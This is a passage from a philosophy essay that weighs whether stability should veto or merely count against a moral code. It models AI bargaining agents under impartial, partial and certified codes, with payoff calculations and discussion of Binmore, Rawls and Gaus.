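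Rule consequentialists have already considered versions of the first two. A reader's comment under Chappell's post quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer's formula, which selects the best of the rules that a human society could realistically accept as its morality. That is a mild veto on codes that could not take hold. Tobia mentions a theory that first excludes codes with some chance of leading to unusually bad results and then maximises expected value. Such a theory might well keep the impartial code, since the worst result of adopting that code in the two-code example is the universal partiality we would have had anyway.

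### What a short-lived code is worth

If instability is a cost, we can try to calculate it. Let each agent have one meeting per unit of time, and measure every code against universal partiality, which gives 1. When a share p of agents is impartial, the average payoff is 1 + 2p, so the surplus is 2p. Starting from 99%, the odds of meeting an impartial agent after time t are 99e^(−t), and the total surplus over all time is

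∫ 2p dt = 2 ln(1 + 99) = 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.2.

The total surplus depends on how rare partial agents are at the start. With an initial share of 0.1% instead of 1%, it rises by 4.6 to about 13.8, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 4.6. Keeping the first few partial agents out therefore adds substantially to the surplus, even if the code will collapse anyway.

The certified code, also starting from 99%, gives a surplus of almost exactly 1 per unit of time and never stops.

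| Time | Impartial share | Total surplus so far, impartial code | Total surplus so far, certified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 40% | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 0% | 9.2 | 20.0 |

The impartial code is ahead in total surplus until about time 9.2. Its lead is greatest at time 4.6, when half of the agents have abandoned it and its surplus per unit of time has fallen to that of the certified code. When the certified code overtakes it depends heavily on how tempting partiality is. If being partial were worth only 0.1 more than being impartial, and an impartial act still added 2 to the total, the impartial code would produce a surplus of 92 before it disappeared, and the certified code would need about 92 units of time to catch up. The temptation could be this small, since hard bargaining gained Anthropic's employees so little in Project Deal.

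An industry could also start with the impartial code and change later. Suppose that at time 3, with 83% of agents still impartial, all the remaining impartial developers switch to the certified code together. Because they are above the one-half barrier, the certified code recovers and spreads to everybody. The industry then stays about 2 ahead of one that used certificates from the start. But at the switch, the payoff to these developers' own customers drops from about 2.5 to 1.7, so developers would be reluctant to switch that early. After time 4.6, fewer than half of agents are still impartial, and it is too late to switch.

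Discounting can reverse the ranking. If a gain's value falls at a constant rate with delay, the impartial code's early gains count for more.

| Discount rate per unit of time | Impartial code | Certified code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | No limit |
| 5% | 8.1 | 20 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 10 |
| 16% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 4 |

At discount rates above about 16%, the impartial code is the better one to adopt even though it dies out. It is not obvious that an impartial theory may discount losses merely because they come later, since a buyer who is cheated in ten years loses as much as one who is cheated today. A better reason for discounting is that new technology or a new law could end the whole market and make both codes irrelevant. A 16% rate corresponds to a chance of about 15% per unit of time that this happens.

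Whether such a rate is realistic depends on how fast developers copy each other. If a unit of time is three months, the market would need a nearly even chance of ending each year. If a unit is five years, a chance of about 3% a year is enough. Slow copying therefore favours the optimal code, because its benefits last longer and something else is more likely to change before they run out.

### Binmore, Rawls and Gaus on codes that last

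Binmore argues most directly for putting stability first. He wants reformers to study the present social contract and every contract that the available levers of power might turn it into. Only then, he says, "is there any point in asking what is optimal". He argues that nobody will agree to a reform on grounds of fairness if its burdens and benefits seem unfair by the standards people already have.

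Binmore's feasible codes differ slightly from stable ones. The certified code is stable, but an industry in which every agent is partial could not reach it by small steps, because a few certified agents would get almost nothing. A reformer who took his advice would want to know both whether a code could survive and whether the industry could reach it from its current state.

Binmore also probably does not support a veto on what counts as right. He admits that he has no source of moral authority and regards his own hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing. On this view, no code is right independently of what people want, so there is no independent standard of rightness for a feasibility test to overrule. The test limits what it makes sense to campaign for, and someone who does believe in an independently right code could accept that limit too.

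Rawls comes closer to saying that instability counts against a moral theory itself. He calls a conception of justice "seriously defective" if, given human psychology, it fails to give people the desire to act on it. Yet he adds that the criterion of stability "is not decisive", and that people choosing principles would prefer the more stable ones if other things were equal. On this view, instability alone does not rule a conception out, and is treated more like a disadvantage to be weighed against its merits.

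He also argues that utilitarian principles are less stable than his own. They require those who lose out to accept their losses because others gain more, which takes a degree of sympathy that he thinks is relatively rare. His own principles guarantee that nobody's claims are overridden for a larger total benefit, and people tend to care about institutions that clearly serve their interests. This argument is a problem for any rule consequentialist whose best code regularly sacrifices some people. It has little force in the two-code example, because everybody gains from universal impartiality. It would have more force against an impartial code under which sellers of old cars lost money year after year for the sake of buyers.

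Stability in Rawls's sense depends on people's motives, whereas in the models of imitation it depends on payoffs. Thrasher and Vallier (2018), in *Political Stability in the Open Society*, explain that a society is stable for the right reasons, in Rawls's sense, when people comply for moral reasons and not merely because of penalties. Rawls therefore rules out stabilising a society by deception, as with Plato's noble lie. A developer that kept customers loyal to an honest agent by falsely telling them that bluffing never works would fail this standard. A rule consequentialist would worry about such a lie mainly because customers might find it out.

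Gaus's account of moral rules gives a reason to require stability. In a chapter replying to the political theorist Russell Hardin, he argues that something is a genuine social-moral rule for a person only if she endorses it and believes that enough of her group follow it and that enough of them expect her to follow it. If "enough" means half, the impartial code stops being a social rule at time 4.6, although nearly half of the agents still follow it. An unstable code would then cease to be the group's morality, as well as losing value.

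Gaus's chapter also gives some grounds for optimism. He is impressed by the evidence that people who have internalised a rule follow it even when they lose a lot by doing so. He adds that a moral duty to hunt stag could steady cooperation when people make mistakes, and that plausible models of internalised rules often end with a mixture of rule-followers and opportunists. If 60% of agents in such a mixture stayed impartial permanently, the average payoff would be 2.2, compared with 2 for everyone under the certified code. Rejecting the impartial code because some people abandoned it would then have meant choosing a worse one.

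### Letting the least scrupulous set the standard

The most serious objection to treating stability as a veto is that it makes right and wrong depend on what the worst competitor can succeed in doing. Suppose somebody learns to forge certificates, and a forged certificate lowers its holder's payoff by 1, as a real one does. A forger gets 4 − 1 = 3 from each certified agent, while certified agents get only 2 from each other, so the certified code is no longer stable. If stability is a veto, the code that required certified agents to be honest with each other loses its justification because somebody learned to forge certificates.

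Binmore gives a harsher example. He asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle believed that barbarians were natural slaves. That may be sound advice about campaigns, though a slave might have disagreed. But the veto fails as a theory of right and wrong, because it would mean that a code forbidding slavery was unjustified in Athens because the Athenians were not ready for it.

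The objection succeeds only in part if instability counts against a code without ruling it out. Forgery does lower the expected value of the certified code, perhaps enough for another code to overtake it, so wrongdoers still influence which code is best. But they already have this kind of influence under rule consequentialism, where rules about punishment exist only because some people break the other rules. Forgers also cannot cancel the good that the certified code does before forgeries become common.

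If stability matters only for promotion, the objection doesn't affect what is right, though it can matter again when a single developer decides what to do. The comment under Chappell's post supposes that AI has no benefits, and that it has a 2% chance of ending the world if I develop it and a 30% chance if somebody else does so first. A general rule against developing AI would be good, but it would still be good for me to develop it. The commenter offers this as a problem for Huemer's theory, but it is equally a reason to be wary of giving each developer separate advice, because if every developer thinks it is the careful one, they will all go ahead. Advice about which code to promote has to specify whether it is for one developer or for all of them together.

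Separating the right code from the promoted one has a drawback. A developer would have to believe that the impartial code is right, train its agents to follow another, and perhaps explain this to the public. The conflict is smaller if the impartially justified code contains an exception like Hooker's, which allows people to withhold impartial treatment from those who won't reciprocate it. Much of what certified agents do to partial ones would then be permissible. It would still be wrong to bluff an honest agent that lacks a certificate, or a car buyer who bargains in person and could not obtain one, and a developer could forbid this. Certified agents would then need another way to tell honest agents without certificates from dishonest ones that claim to have lost theirs.

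Chappell would probably ask why we need the right code at all. On Chappell's preferred view, we should each internalise the rules that are best for us to internalise, and these are only guides to doing the most good. The same rules may not suit everybody. Uniformity matters a great deal in this market, though, because an impartial agent without a certificate gets 0 from a certified one. A mixture of two honest codes can therefore be worse for the followers of one of them than a market full of bluffers.

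### Stable codes that are terrible or hard to improve

Many stable codes are bad. Universal partiality is one, and people who punish those who fail to punish can make almost any norm stable.

This objection is weakened by the fact that stability is only a necessary condition, so a terrible stable code is justified only if it is better than every other stable code. The problem remains when all the stable codes are terrible. If certificates do not exist, the partial code is the only stable code in the two-code example. Someone who rejects every unstable code must then say either that the partial code is justified or that no code is. If an act is wrong only when the justified code forbids it, the second answer means that nothing is wrong. Treating instability as a disadvantage to be weighed against a code's benefits avoids this problem, because the impartial code still gets credit for its 9.2.

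*Stability, Political and Conception* distinguishes the stability of a conception of justice from that of a political system. A market in which every agent bluffs might run smoothly for decades, but that would show only that the market was stable. Rawls's definition of stability allows institutions to change as long as they stay just, or nearly so. On that definition, a slide from honest dealing into permanent bluffing is a failure of stability, however settled the bluffing becomes.

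Even a good stable code has a disadvantage, because rules in equilibrium are hard to replace with better ones, as Thrasher and Vallier point out. They think we should expect to be wrong about a good deal, as nineteenth-century British liberals were in defending imperialism and paternalism. Ślepowroński notes that for Binmore, too, a society can remain stuck in an inefficient equilibrium after a new technology has made better arrangements possible. This could happen with the certified code if somebody invented a free way to prove honesty. Agents that used it instead of a certificate would get nothing from the certified majority at first, even though everyone would do better if all switched.

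Thrasher and Vallier propose two layers of rules. The rules for settling disputes and changing other rules should be stable, while ordinary laws should be robust, meaning that they can settle into a new equilibrium after an innovator challenges them. AI developers could do something similar by fixing the rule that each of them publishes its code and lets outsiders test its agents, while leaving the contents of the codes open to revision. All three ways of counting stability have to allow for the need for revision. If instability is a veto, the stability requirement does not account for the fact that a code can also be too stable. If instability only counts against a code, rigidity should count against it too.

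### Which rivals a code has to withstand

Hardly any code resists every possible rival. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved this for pure strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the certified code has the same weakness. An agent that carries a certificate but never checks anyone else's earns a payoff of 2 among certified agents, the same as they do, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once more than a third of certified agents have stopped checking, a partial newcomer averages more than 2 and can invade. Requiring a code to resist every rival would therefore rule out the certified code and almost every other code.

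The natural reply is to require a code to resist only likely invaders. Rawls allows for this when he calls a system practically stable if its own forces restore it, or keep it close enough, after normal disturbances. Mackie likewise defines an evolutionarily stable strategy in relation to particular alternatives, and Binmore remarks that biologists seldom worry about the details concerning ties. An agent that would depart from the code only in a situation that never arises is not much of a threat.

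The likely invaders can still threaten a code, however. Suppose that each agent paid 1 to inspect the other instead of paying to prove its own honesty. Two inspecting agents would still get 2 each, and partial agents would still gain nothing by bluffing. But an honest agent that skipped the inspections would get 3 from the inspecting ones. A developer looking for savings would probably try that first, with no intention of cheating anyone, and partial agents would follow once inspections had become rare. Certificates avoid the problem because an honest agent that doesn't pay for one gets nothing. Testing a code only against partial agents would miss this difference between inspections and certificates.

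A developer also has to consider how large an invasion is likely to be. If five equally large developers compete and their agents meet only rivals' agents, the certified code can survive one defection, because the defector gets 1 while the others average 1.5. After a second defection, both codes earn 1. In a market of three developers, a single defection produces this tie, so the code is less secure there.

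Once we have estimated which rivals will appear, how many agents will follow them and how fast others will copy them, we have most of what we need to calculate a code's expected value over time, and there is little point in then reducing the estimate to a verdict of stable or unstable. The best argument for keeping a stability threshold is that such estimates are poor. Gaus doubts that anybody can predict a complex society well enough to steer it, and a calculation that runs to time 9.2 and beyond depends on many such predictions. A developer that distrusted its forecasts might reasonably prefer a code with a large invasion barrier to one with a higher calculated value. Stability would then be a precaution, and an optimal code that failed the stability test could still be the right one to work towards.
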